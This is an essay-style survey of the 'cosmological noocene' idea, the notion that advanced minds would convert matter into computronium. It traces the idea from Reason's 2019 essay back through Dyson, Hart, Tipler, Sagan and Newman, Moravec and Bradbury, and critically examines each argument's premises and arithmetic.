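# The Cosmological Noocene: Would Advanced Intelligence Turn the Universe into Computers?

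## The argument as stated in 2019

The cosmological noocene is a hypothetical state of the universe in which intelligent beings have turned nearly all the matter within their reach, including asteroids, planets and stars, into computers for minds to run on. Writers on the subject usually call this material computronium, meaning matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT came up with the idea of computronium in 1991, as a programmable material that could model almost any real object. The subject belongs to both futurism and astronomy, because a civilisation that took its own star apart should look odd through a telescope.

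The name comes from *The Cosmological Noocene*, a seven-paragraph essay that appeared at the end of June 2019 on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for medical control of ageing. Its author, who writes under the name Reason, founded the site and Repair Biotechnologies, a company working on diseased arteries and the ageing thymus. The Fight Aging! newsletter of 1 July 2019 carried the essay between a report on biotech firms presenting to investors and an item on repairing the heart. The essay fits there because Reason treats disease and ageing as problems of control over molecules. People with that much control over their bodies would also have it over rocks, and would live long enough to care what happens to the rocks.

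"Noocene" combines "noosphere" with "-cene", the ending geologists use for epochs such as the Holocene. "Noosphere" came out of conversations in 1920s Paris between the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the mathematician Édouard Le Roy. Christian (2017), in *The Noösphere*, translates it as "the sphere of mind", a layer of thought around the Earth comparable to the atmosphere. Teilhard called it "the thinking envelope of the Earth", a phrase that Robert Wright quotes in Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*. Reason's version has no outer boundary, but it keeps Vernadsky's view that the noosphere was no accident of human will, which Victoria Myznikova recounts on the Environment & Society Portal (2023). The word "Noocene" on its own is older than the essay. *Around the Anthropocene in Eighty Names* (Chwałczyk, 2020),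 a survey of rival names for the present epoch, credits it to a 2017 paper by H. Zwart.

### Five steps to a converted universe

Reason's argument is in continuous prose, without numbers or labels. Put in order, it has five steps, which are named below for convenience.

1. Minds can run as software, and manufacturing becomes good enough to rebuild almost any matter at little cost (the cheap-conversion premise).
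2. Any piece of matter is worth more as part of a thinking system than in any other use (the value premise).
3. Minds can edit themselves and their offspring. Whatever most of them want at first, those that choose an urge to grow end up as the majority (the selection premise).
4. Every natural body therefore reaches a crossover, the point at which it becomes worth more dismantled for computing than left as it is. Reason mentions asteroids, moons, planetary crusts and stars.
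5. Conversion, meaning the dismantling of natural bodies and their rebuilding as computing machinery, spreads from its home star to other stars and galaxies without stopping (the reach premise).

Reason concludes that our descendants will turn our whole future light cone into intelligence. The future light cone is everything that a signal sent today at the speed of light could ever reach. Nobody has to plan this outcome, which Reason calls "economic inevitability", because it results from a great many separate choices, with some kinds of choice more frequent than others.

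Reason argues for only some of these steps. Reason offers the cheap-conversion premise as a sketch of the future, without dates. A July 2018 essay, *Blind Upon the Eve of Apotheosis*, gives a fuller version, in which brain research, brain-computer interfaces and software models of nerve tissue converge until minds can move into hardware, perhaps one neuron at a time, with a tiny machine replacing each cell. Minds in that form can copy themselves, so little limits how fast their numbers grow. The 2019 essay adds that anything will cost almost nothing to build, given a design and the raw materials. If that is right, raw materials remain scarce, and the people who do well are those who own the most matter or use theirs best. Reason concedes in the earlier essay that a software mind might need far fewer resources than a human being does today. The pressure on matter would then have to come from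 the number of minds, or from minds that never stop enlarging themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its value premise, and Reason asserts without support, in one sentence, that matter is "most economically efficient" as part of an intelligent entity. Reason does explain that one thinking system could outdo another by using a larger share of its matter to process and move data, and less for power supply, repair and other upkeep. But this only ranks computers against each other, and gives no reason to think a computer is better than a forest or a star left to burn. Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and Reason never specifies the output. If the output is money, somebody must be paying, and in the final state the only possible customers are other minds built of the same stuff, whose wants the essay doesn't describe. Reason also doesn't estimate how much thinking a kilogram of matter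 could support, model the market in which the thinking sells, or explain who values it.

Once someone accepts the value premise, the crossover follows almost by arithmetic. Let N be an asteroid's value if left alone, C its value as a computer, and D the cost of rebuilding it. The owner gains by dismantling it once C − D exceeds N. The value premise puts C above N, and cheap manufacturing pushes D towards zero, so this eventually happens. The weak point is that N and C depend on who is valuing the asteroid, whereas Reason writes as though everyone agreed on one price for each asteroid. For an owner who would not part with Saturn at any price, N has no upper limit and the crossover never comes.

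A reader of the essay, posting as Mark, suggested that the condition could also fail if there is plenty of computing power in the space between atoms or in folded-up dimensions, because then nobody would need to touch the wider universe. The physics is a guess, but the economic point doesn't depend on it. A star ten light years away is worth dismantling only if the next unit of computing takes fewer resources there than at home.

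That also bears on the reach premise, which Reason covers in one sentence. It says the change will go outward "without end, driven by simple economic considerations", but gives no speed, distance or cost. The considerations are not obviously simple. Even a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so whoever pays for a distant colony will wait a long time for any return and may never get one. The colonists might have their own reasons for going.

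### Why the parks would not last

Reason does argue for the selection premise. Reason grants that evolved beings are not single-minded about growth: "We have parks and entertainment industries, for example." Engineered minds could be just as easygoing, but they can also rewrite their own motives and those of their offspring, and the changes that bring an economic advantage will prosper. Growth can win out without persuading the whole population, because a few members can choose it and then outgrow everyone else.

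Reason leaves out the arithmetic, but it is simple. Suppose that one mind in a million wants to grow and adds 1% a year to its holdings, while all the others stay as they are. After roughly 1,400 years it owns as much as the rest put together. If it adds only 0.01% a year, this takes about 138,000 years, which is still short compared with the life of a star. A comment under the 2018 essay shows the same pressure on one person. A reader called Antonio wrote that he had no interest in augmenting his mind and would do it only to survive, for example in a very competitive society.

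Antonio also commented on the 2019 essay, objecting that other intelligences might not find it attractive to become one enormous entity. A reader called Naufrage replied that this makes no difference, since the few who do should take over. Antonio answered that the others might fight it, "like we fight cancer." This seems to me to be the gap that matters in the argument, because selection favours growth only as long as nobody stops it.

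Many cells in the human body could multiply faster than they do, and the body has elaborate ways of killing those that try. A society of minds able to inspect one another's code might police itself in the same way, most easily at the start, when the growers are one in a million. But bodies often fail to stop such cells eventually, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

In Reason's forecast, the parks are a temporary stage. The solar system is a wilderness now, will be a collection of parks "in ages ahead", and will then be turned into computing machinery like everything else. Two pressures close the parks. The growth-minded majority cares less about them, and their matter keeps gaining value as computing machinery, so keeping them means giving up more and more. Neither pressure is decisive by itself. A majority that wants growth does not automatically own what the minority owns, and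 city parks survive on some of the most expensive building land in the world because the law keeps them off the market.

Reason would presumably reply that protection has to hold in every generation, because a dismantled planet is gone for good. If the protection has a 1% chance of failing in each century, the chance that a park lasts 100,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. But this assumes the risk stays the same. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether very long-lived minds could make promises that hold, which Reason does not discuss.

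The essay also leaves out politics. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, pointed out that it doesn't mention values, culture, slavery or war, and asked whether Reason was describing a "posthuman cosmic neoliberalism" in which wildly different minds all happen to share a libertarian culture of trade and noninterference. Politics could change what happens to the parks. They could disappear long before any crossover if the strong take matter instead of buying it, or last for ever if a single ruler likes scenery.

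### The Wilderness Paradox

Reason then applies the forecast to other intelligences. Stars and planets exist in vast numbers, and astronomers find complex organic molecules wherever they can look for them. Nothing about our situation seems special, so other intelligences should have arisen before us (the commonness premise). The universe is also very old compared with the time it took to produce human beings. By the five steps above, some of those earlier intelligences should have converted their surroundings long ago, yet we see no trace of them.

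This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilisations exist and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question in conversation in 1950, though the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had written something similar in an unpublished 1933 manuscript. Robert Gray, as summarised in Centauri Dreams (2015), considers the usual story about Fermi a misunderstanding. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper by D. G. Stephenson.

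Reason prefers the name "Wilderness Paradox", which also changes the question. People usually ask Fermi's question about visitors, and there are many possible reasons why none have come, such as the resources the trip would take. Reason asks why everything out to the limits of the visible universe looks natural and unaltered. This puzzle does not depend on anyone visiting Earth, because one growing civilisation in a galaxy should be enough to change how the galaxy looks. Every further galaxy that looks untouched makes the puzzle worse.

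Within two days, a reader called Joe pointed out that distant light is old. A civilisation a billion light years away could have rebuilt its whole region half a billion years ago, and we would still see the region as it was before. Mark agreed, and guessed that there might be one intelligent species per galaxy or fewer. Joe's objection weakens the part of the essay that relies on distance, because astronomers count more galaxies by looking further away, where the galaxies they see are younger. It matters little nearby, since light crosses the Milky Way in about 100,000 years and arrives from the Andromeda galaxy in about 2.5 million, both short periods in a history of nearly 14 billion years. Joe also suggested that life everywhere might have needed about as long as it did here, leaving everyone at roughly our stage. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since a head start of ten million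 years is less than a thousandth of the age of the universe.

The simplest way to avoid the paradox is to drop the premise that intelligence is common. Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, in a paper discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024), point out that there is no paradox if no other technological species exists. A commenter on the essay made a similar case, listing reasons why most stars and planets might be bad places for life. Reason finds our uniqueness implausible because the universe looks much the same in every direction. But this shows only that the ingredients for minds are everywhere, not how often they produce minds, and Reason concedes that a single known case is a poor basis for estimating that.

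Reason briefly considers two other explanations. One is the Great Filter, the idea that one or more extremely unlikely steps lie between a barren world and a species that takes stars apart. Reason finds this less satisfying with each untouched galaxy found. The other is the simulation argument, according to which our world is a computer model run by someone else. Reason thinks this is the only consistent answer that needs no new science, but sets it aside because, if it is true, nobody can do anything useful about it.

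Reason therefore concludes that "some vital and important understanding is missing." This is fair, but Reason looks for the missing piece almost entirely outside the first five steps, describing conversion on a vast scale as something "we know is possible and inevitable". Logically, the error could also be in those steps. Together with the commonness premise and the assumption that we could see the result from here, they imply that we should see a converted sky. The sky looks natural, so at least one of the premises is false, and it may well be one about our own future.

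Suppose the cheap-conversion, value, selection, reach and commonness premises and the assumption of visibility are all independent, and someone is 95% confident in each except the value premise, to which they give 50%. On learning from the untouched sky that the six cannot all be true, they should lower the value premise to about 18% and each of the others only to about 92%. If they had doubted commonness instead, it would drop to 18%. The untouched sky therefore counts mainly against whichever premise a person trusted least beforehand, and deciding which one deserves the least trust requires examining the premises themselves.

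The essay is not much help with that because it briefly restates much older ideas. In 1992, the roboticist Hans Moravec described matter turning into thinking machinery. Hardly anyone outside Fight Aging! uses the name "cosmological noocene", and the people who worked out the individual steps, with numbers, did so under other names. The physicist Freeman Dyson was the first of them to ask, in 1960, how an advanced civilisation would change the appearance of its star.

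## Starlight, colonists and the empty sky, 1960 to 1983

Dyson wanted a way for astronomers to find aliens who had no interest in being found. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had proposed listening for radio signals from nearby stars, but that only works if somebody is transmitting. *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Dyson's one-page report in *Science* of June 1960, proposed looking instead for waste heat, which any working machine must give off and which is visible from afar as infrared light.

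### A planet spread around a star

Dyson argued that because industry takes thousands of years to develop and stars last for billions, any civilisation we observe has almost certainly existed for millions of years and is far ahead of us. He then assumed that its population had grown until it ran into a limit, as the economist Thomas Malthus thought populations do. The limits are matter and energy. In our solar system, he estimated, the most anyone might hope to use is the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10³⁰ grams, and the Sun's entire energy output, 4 × 10³³ ergs per second (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule).

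Dyson did some sums to argue that a civilisation could use up a planet and a star. If population and industry grow by 1% a year, they multiply by a million million in about 3,000 years, and outgrow their home planet well before then. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it needs about 10⁴⁴ ergs, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread in a shell around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer two or three metres thick. Dyson thought a shell that thick would be habitable, with room for the machinery to catch the sunlight.

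The shell must radiate as much energy as it absorbs. At that distance it settles at 200 to 300 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a cold day on Earth, and glows in the infrared at about 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere lets through light of 8 to 12 microns, so Dyson suggested scanning the sky for dark objects the size of the Earth's orbit that shine only in the infrared or, if that was too hard, for visible stars with more infrared around them than expected. Astronomers have run such searches since the 1980s.

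Dyson wrote of an "artificial biosphere", which science fiction writers turned into the Dyson sphere. He soon explained that he meant "a loose collection or swarm of objects", each in its own orbit. Many people instead picture a solid ball, which would collapse or drift into its star. Dyson never took the idea very seriously, and called it "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

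Dyson's claim gets bolder as the paper goes on. Early on he insists that he is describing only what may have happened elsewhere, but by the end he expects "any intelligent species" to enclose its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. The arithmetic supports the modest version. A species that grew by 1% a year for 3,000 years would want a star's worth of power and could get it, but that doesn't show that any species would keep growing for that long. Dyson's aliens have bodies and are not computers, so they use Jupiter for floors to stand on and power stations.

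Four years later the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated how powerful a signal would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it. The numbers were very high, as Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) recounts, so he sorted civilisations by the power at their disposal. Type I used about as much as humanity did in 1964, or 4 × 10¹⁹ ergs per second in the definition that Ćirković (2016) quotes. Type II can harness the whole output of its star, a hundred trillion times more, and Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy. (Later writers usually redefine Type I as using all the energy that reaches a planet, which humanity doesn't yet do.) A finished Dyson sphere would make its builders Type II. The scale measures only how much energy a civilisation uses, not what the energy is used for.

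A population growing at 1% a year doubles in 70 years, so 70 years after enclosing its star in a Dyson sphere it would need a second star. The radio astronomer von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that moving to other stars cannot solve this, even with perfect technology. If settlers spread outwards in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows as the cube of the time elapsed, so after *t* years it is growing by a fraction of about 3/*t* a year. After 300 years that rate is down to 1%, and from then on the population grows faster than its territory. Overcrowding could explain a Dyson sphere, but it is a poor reason for settling a galaxy, and anyone who expects colonists to arrive needs to propose another motive.

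### Nobody is here

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If such beings existed in our galaxy, he argued, some would eventually have developed space travel and settled everywhere, as people have settled the Earth. Since none are here, none exist in our galaxy. Hart knew that this argument was too quick, and most of his paper examines ways to avoid its conclusion.

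Hart argued that neither the difficulty of interstellar travel nor a lack of time is likely to explain why no aliens have reached Earth. He calculated that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius in 88 years. With nuclear fusion, it would need to set out with only about nine times its own weight in fuel, even if two-thirds of the energy were wasted. The crew could sleep through the trip, live for thousands of years, or raise children on the way. If every colony sent out its own ships, the frontier would cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the settlers rested between voyages for as long as they travelled. Hart put the total at 2 million years at most. The galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that, so a lack of time could explain the absence of aliens only if the first travellers set out within the last 2 million years.

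Most explanations for the absence of extraterrestrials appeal to motive. Advanced beings might prefer contemplation to travel, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a zoo. Hart replied that contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of Vega stayed home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants stayed home a thousand years later, or why everyone on Procyon, Sirius and Altair made the same choice. He wrote that an explanation from motive fails unless it applies "to every race in the Galaxy, and at every time."

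The strength of the rule depends on how many civilisations there are. Hart mentions 10,000. If each has a 99.9% chance of never colonising, and they decide independently, the chance that they all stay at home is about 1 in 22,000. With only ten civilisations, each 90% likely to stay, the chance is 35%. The rule therefore matters mainly if intelligence is common. It also assumes that the choices are independent. If every civilisation had the same strong reason to stay put, they might all do so without sharing a culture. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other astronomers now call any appeal to universal behaviour the "monocultural fallacy". But an appeal to a universal reason is a better argument than an appeal to universal taste.

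### Probes that copy themselves

Hart's argument relied on crews, but the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending a von Neumann machine instead. He did so in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981), the Catalan version of his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". A von Neumann machine can build anything it has a program for, including itself, and the mathematician John von Neumann had proved that such a machine is possible in theory. Tipler added that human beings are already machines of this kind, but specialised for the surface of the Earth.

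The probe arrives in the outskirts of another star's system and uses the comets and asteroids there to build copies of itself and its rocket. It sends the copies to the nearest stars, where they do the same. The senders pay only for the first few probes, which Tipler estimated would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The probes could also carry the genetic instructions for their makers, and grow and raise colonists on arrival.

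Tipler gave two estimates of how long self-copying probes would take to spread through the galaxy. With the chemical rockets of the 1970s, and a swing past Jupiter and the Sun for extra speed, probes could travel at about 90 kilometres per second and reach every star in 300 million years. A probe going at a twentieth of the speed of light would cross the typical five light years between stars in a century. If it took another century to copy itself, the frontier would move five light years every 200 years and cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in 4 million years. Both times are much shorter than the age of the galaxy, which Tipler took to be at least 11 billion years. The death of the senders wouldn't explain an absence of probes either, since the probes would carry on without them.

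Tipler held that nearly every motive for sending radio messages is a better motive for sending a probe. A probe doesn't have to guess which frequency the aliens use, and it returns scientific data even if there aren't any aliens. He suggested that if it found aliens who failed to notice it, it could put a thousand-mile Coca-Cola advertisement into orbit around their planet. He also argued that every living thing on Earth has a phase in which it disperses into new territory, so at least some group within an intelligent species would try to send probes, and one successful probe is enough.

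Readers of a shorter version attacked it in letters, which appear with Tipler's answer in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982). The astronomer Frank Drake, a pioneer of the radio searches, complained of a readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable", a criticism that applies equally to Reason's essay. Drake calculated that a probe fast enough to give results within about a century would use as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years. Tipler accepted Drake's figure for the probe's energy of motion, but replied that thermonuclear explosions could supply it at a hundredth of Drake's cost or less. His own plan began with a slow probe, which chemical rockets could launch, but its owners would have to wait 10,000 years or more for any news. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher at MIT, thought the odds of a species spending 30 billion dollars on those terms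 might be below one in ten billion, in which case every habitable planet in the galaxy could have intelligent life on it. Those odds are small enough to cover the whole galaxy, as Hart's rule requires, but Gerver had no evidence for them. Tipler's argument also had political effects. Senator William Proxmire cited him in 1981 when he had NASA's search for alien signals struck from the next year's budget.

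### Too dangerous to build

Carl Sagan and William Newman published their reply, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", in 1983. Newman and Sagan (1978) had already argued in *Galactic Civilizations* that colonisation would be slow. They treated it like the spread of an animal population, with each world supporting a limited number of people, who move on mostly when it is crowded. Drake (1985) reported that on this model, colonising the galaxy takes about as long as the galaxy has existed. This is a reasonable answer to Hart, whose argument depends on settlers wanting to leave home, but a weaker one to Tipler, because probes don't need crowding to make them move on.

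Sagan and Newman objected that probes copying themselves without limit would multiply exponentially. They calculated that a single probe could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years, a figure that *Cosmological thinking* (2010) repeats. The figure is more plausible than it sounds. Tipler's probe weighed about a thousand tons, and the galaxy's stars weigh as much as about 2 × 10³⁵ such probes. A single probe would reach that number in about 120 doublings, so each doubling could take 17,000 years and the total would still be about 2 million.

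In this scenario the galaxy is converted as thoroughly as Reason's, but into more probes. Sagan and Newman concluded that no prudent society would build the first one, because anyone able to build it could also see that a faulty copy might ignore its instructions, consume the galaxy and eventually threaten its makers. They also argued that a species that stays aggressive after inventing weapons of mass destruction soon uses them on itself, so the societies that last long enough to reach other stars are the least aggressive and the least likely to want a galaxy. If someone did build the probes, others might build machines to hunt and destroy them.

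The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had made a similar case in a 1982 letter, but his wise society still sends out probes, keeping them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). Thousands of such territories could fit in the galaxy with little overlap.

By Hart's rule, this reply works only if every civilisation, and every faction within it able to build a probe, refrains for as long as it lasts. If a single lapse would consume the galaxy in 2 million years, as Sagan and Newman's own figure implies, then there has never been one in 10 billion years. Their explanation is still better than the appeal to contemplation, because the danger comes from the machine and is the same for everyone, so it could restrain societies that have nothing else in common. But people often see a danger and go ahead anyway, as everyone who built nuclear weapons did, knowing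 what they could do.

It also matters whether the probes can be made safe. Tipler had worried about losing control of them in his original paper, and suggested building the controls into the program so that a copy without them wouldn't run. (If that failed, he said, a runaway probe would be an intelligent being with a right to its freedom.) Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, favours a built-in cap on the number of copies. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, compares the probes to cells. Visiting every star takes about 100 billion copyings, and a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet plenty of people never get cancer. The comparison is loose, since a cancer dies with its patient while a malignant probe could spread through the galaxy. Even so, it raises a problem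 for Sagan and Newman. If engineers can make probes safe, prudent societies have no reason to refrain from building them, and Tipler's question comes back. If they can't, one reckless society is enough to ruin the galaxy. Either way, there should be traces of probes unless nobody ever built one.

The argument still fails if hunters pursue the probes. Wiley points out that the hunters must also stop to copy themselves, while the original probes keep moving outwards with a head start. Kipping cites simulations by the astronomer Duncan Forgan in which predators made little difference to the number of probes.

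An explanation is more likely to pass Hart's test if it relies on something that happens to probes whatever their makers want. Kowald (2016) offers such an explanation in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* He argues that machines built from imperfect parts make slightly worse machines, which make worse ones still, until the line breaks down. He finds that when resources and lifespans are limited, the best probe design always ends this way, leaving each civilisation with a small sphere of probes around it. But this result depends on errors piling up from copy to copy, and Tipler's defenders doubt that they would. Wiley gives the example of computer memory, which refreshes itself thousands of times a second with hardly any mistakes.

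Neither side had much evidence about what aliens want. Hart pointed to the human species, which had "colonized every portion of the globe it could", but added that this doesn't prove others would behave the same way. Tipler generalised from all life on Earth, and Sagan and Newman from the nuclear standoff of their own decade. Yet the two sides' claims about motive are compatible, since a species could be peaceful enough to survive its own weapons and still spread to every star it can reach. Self-destruction would eliminate violent species before they leave home, and among the survivors, those that spread would end up everywhere, a process that the economist Robin Hanson later modelled.

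They also all treated matter as a means to something else. Dyson's aliens want room and energy, and Hart's want planets to live on. Tipler imagined machines with minds as good as ours, but he had them mine asteroids for rocket parts and did not consider that they might have their own use for the asteroids.

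## Thinking as the best use of matter, 1988 to 1999

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that intelligent machines would want the asteroids as material for more thinking machinery. He did not explain why until 1992, when he gave an economic reason.

### Moving a mind out of its brain

The forecast comes from his book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article drawn from the book, Moravec (1989) estimated that a computer needs about 10 trillion instructions a second to match a human brain. He started from the retina, which sends about ten results a second along each of a million nerve fibres. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to compute each result, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise.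 He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. They did so soon after 2000, but nobody has yet moved a human mind into a computer.

Moravec imagined the move as an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If they notice no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the patient opens their eyes in a new body. Reason's version follows much the same procedure on a smaller scale, replacing each cell with a tiny machine.

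A mind in that form could copy itself, travel between planets as a laser beam, or think a thousand times faster than before. At that speed a second would feel like about a quarter of an hour, so the mind would soon want to change its tendency to get bored. Moravec expected it to swap memories and skills with other minds until nobody remained a separate person for long. In his last paragraph he forecast a civilisation "spreading outward from the sun, converting nonlife into mind". He thought similar civilisations might be expanding elsewhere and could merge if they met, but he did not ask why nobody had seen one.

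### Running out of frontier

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) described the bubble as an economy in which competing organisations of robots spread through space. As their territory grows, a shrinking share of it is undeveloped. He gave no figures, but simple geometry supports the claim. If only the outermost light year is still being developed, it makes up 27% of the volume of a sphere ten light years in radius, but 0.3% of one with a radius of 1,000 light years. Almost everyone then lives in the interior, where all the matter already has an owner, and can get ahead only by doing more with what they have. Moravec compared this to the miniaturisation of computers. He expected it to continue until "every bit of activity is a meaningful computation", and called the result a cyberspace.

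Reason's value premise lacks this argument, which explains why matter would become more valuable as a computer and who would want it. Moravec's competitors are programs, and a program needs memory and processing time as we need land and food. But the argument works only for a society of programs. People with bodies who ran out of new land would also use their land more intensively, but they would build flats and greenhouses rather than computers. Moravec also wrote that only an infinitesimal share of existing matter is doing "interesting work", but that share depends on who is judging, and a botanist would put it higher.

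Moravec asked his readers to suppose that most of the inhabited universe is already a computer network, where programs live beside copied human minds and trade what they make for memory and computing time. Some do the equivalent of manual work, converting raw matter into cyberspace or improving the parts already there. Others design better computers, or write programs that customers can add to their own minds. Agents find deals for a commission, banks store and trade computing space, and artists sell work at prices that depend on taste. Anyone who can't cover their running costs shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture. Moravec found the closest parallel in the life of corporations.

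A market like this might sustain a converted universe, but he assumed the conversion at the outset, so he hasn't shown that it would happen. His artists also make it less certain, because if one customer will pay for a sculpture purely out of taste, another might pay for an untouched moon, and its owner would then have a reason to leave it alone. And since his workers can either convert new matter or improve what they have, they need to convert less as they get better at improving.

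Human beings would do badly in this economy. A copied mind that insists on a simulated body, and on seeing its data as books or treasure chests, pays extra for each illusion. Moravec compared it to a deep-sea diver in a heavy suit trying to keep up with dolphins. To save money, it drops the simulated body, then most of the sensory detail, and finally buys new ways of thinking from the artificial intelligences until nothing human remains. Each step is voluntary and makes sense at the time. Moravec added that superminds would replay our history so often, using only a tiny part of their effort, that the present moment is almost certainly a replay. This is a form of the simulation argument, which Reason sets aside.

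### A solar system full of cities

Moravec estimated that 10¹⁵ bits could encode a human mind, and allowed a thousand times more for its body and surroundings. That makes 10¹⁸ bits a person and 10²⁴ bits for a city of a million. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶. If every 100 atoms stored one bit, they would store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities. That is 100 million cities for every star in the visible universe, of which he counted 10²². (He went on to give 10⁵¹ cities for the visible universe as a whole, but his own figures multiply to 10⁵².)

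The size of a mind and the thousandfold allowance for its surroundings are both guesses. The figure of 100 atoms per bit is also an assumption, but a cautious one, since DNA stores a bit in 32 atoms and the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for molecular computers need around ten. These last two figures appear in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a survey by the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg of the physical limits on very large computers.

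The atoms are a bigger problem. Nearly all of them are in the Sun, so reaching Moravec's total would require taking the Sun apart, and most of them are hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. Sandberg estimated the mass of heavier elements outside the Sun at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. At 100 atoms a bit, that is enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ cities, roughly 17,000 times fewer than Moravec's total. That is still 6,000 cities for every star in the visible universe, so his general point holds.

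He also counted only the storage these minds would need, not the energy they would use to think. His 10³⁰ cities have 10³⁶ inhabitants. If each of them runs at his own figure of 10 trillion instructions a second, the Sun's whole output provides 4 × 10⁻²³ joules per instruction. Erasing a single bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about 70 times as much. So most of the inhabitants would have to think slowly or take turns, unless their computers were extremely cold or almost never erased anything.

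### What computronium meant

Moravec did not say how to arrange the 100 atoms. Margolus and Toffoli had been working on a similar problem in order to simulate physics. Encyc's *Programmable matter* describes their "programmable matter" as a mass of tiny computing elements, each communicating only with its nearest neighbours. It resembles a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on the present states of the cells around it. Water behaves a little like this, because each part of it pushes only on the parts next to it. Between 1987 and 1993 they built CAM-8, a computer based on the same principle, which Toffoli (2021), a curriculum vitae, credits with embodying programmable matter.

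In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1998) looked forward to a molecular computer built as a crystal of identical elements. It would be easier to design and test because all the irregularities would be in the program. He called it computronium, a word he traced to his own 1992 chapter, and thought a small chunk would outperform all the computers then in the world.

People on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for transforming human beings through technology met in the 1990s, were soon using "computronium" for any matter optimised for computing, not just the crystal. When one of them asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) answered with the passage from Margolus. By the following summer another member, Robert Bradbury, was writing about several computronium materials, each for a different temperature.

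In Margolus's sense, computronium is an invention that might not work, whereas in the later sense it is the best computer that a given lump of matter could become, so the only question is how good that computer would be. Neither meaning bears on whether the lump *should* become a computer. Margolus held that all physical systems process a finite amount of information, so even a rock processes information, though it isn't running a program that anyone chose.

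### Shells within shells

Bradbury, a futurist and technology writer who died in 2011, began his design with the power supply. He thought of the design in late 1997, according to the page *Robert J. Bradbury* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a post to the Extropians, Bradbury (1999) named it the Matrioshka brain after the nested Russian dolls, because he thought an idea needs "a cool name" to become popular. He followed it two weeks later with a longer manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999).

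Dyson imagined aliens putting one layer of collectors around their star. Bradbury proposed several nested layers, with computers in each. The innermost layer runs on starlight, and every other layer runs on waste heat from the one inside it. Each layer has to be cooler than the one inside it, because a machine can only get work out of heat that is flowing towards somewhere colder.

A colder shell also has to be much larger. A surface at half the temperature radiates a sixteenth as much power per square metre, so a shell radiating the same total power needs sixteen times the area, which puts it four times as far from the star. Sandberg estimated that a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at 395 kelvin, hotter than boiling water. By the same rule, a shell four times as far out would be at about 200 kelvin, and one sixteen times as far out, a little inside the orbit of Uranus,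 would be at about 100. Bradbury estimated that a single shell would use about 30% of the star's power and a full set of nested shells 80% to 90%, though the astronomer Jason Wright later found that nesting gains little.

Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, proposed a different material for each range of temperature, from titanium carbide, aluminium oxide and diamond to silicon, organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors. Every layer would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, so that signals between computers had less far to travel. Some elements might run out. He also suspected that the computers would weigh very little compared with their radiators and cooling fluid, which he had not yet worked out.

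He wanted the last layer to be almost as cold as empty space, which is at 2.7 kelvin, but a layer that cold would have to be so large that matter would run short. Sandberg calculated that a single shell would erase the most bits at about 6 kelvin, which puts it 629 light hours from the Sun. Spreading all 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of the solar system's heavier material over a sphere of that size would leave 0.03 grams per square metre, compared with 80 grams per square metre for office paper.

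Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, proposed taking building material from Mercury. A growing array of solar collectors would beam power down to the planet, where electromagnetic launchers all over the surface would throw selected rock into space. The work would speed up as the array grew, and he thought the whole job might take 11 days. Leitl doubted this because Mercury is already hot enough to trouble machines, and even ten times as much incoming power seemed too little for such a schedule.

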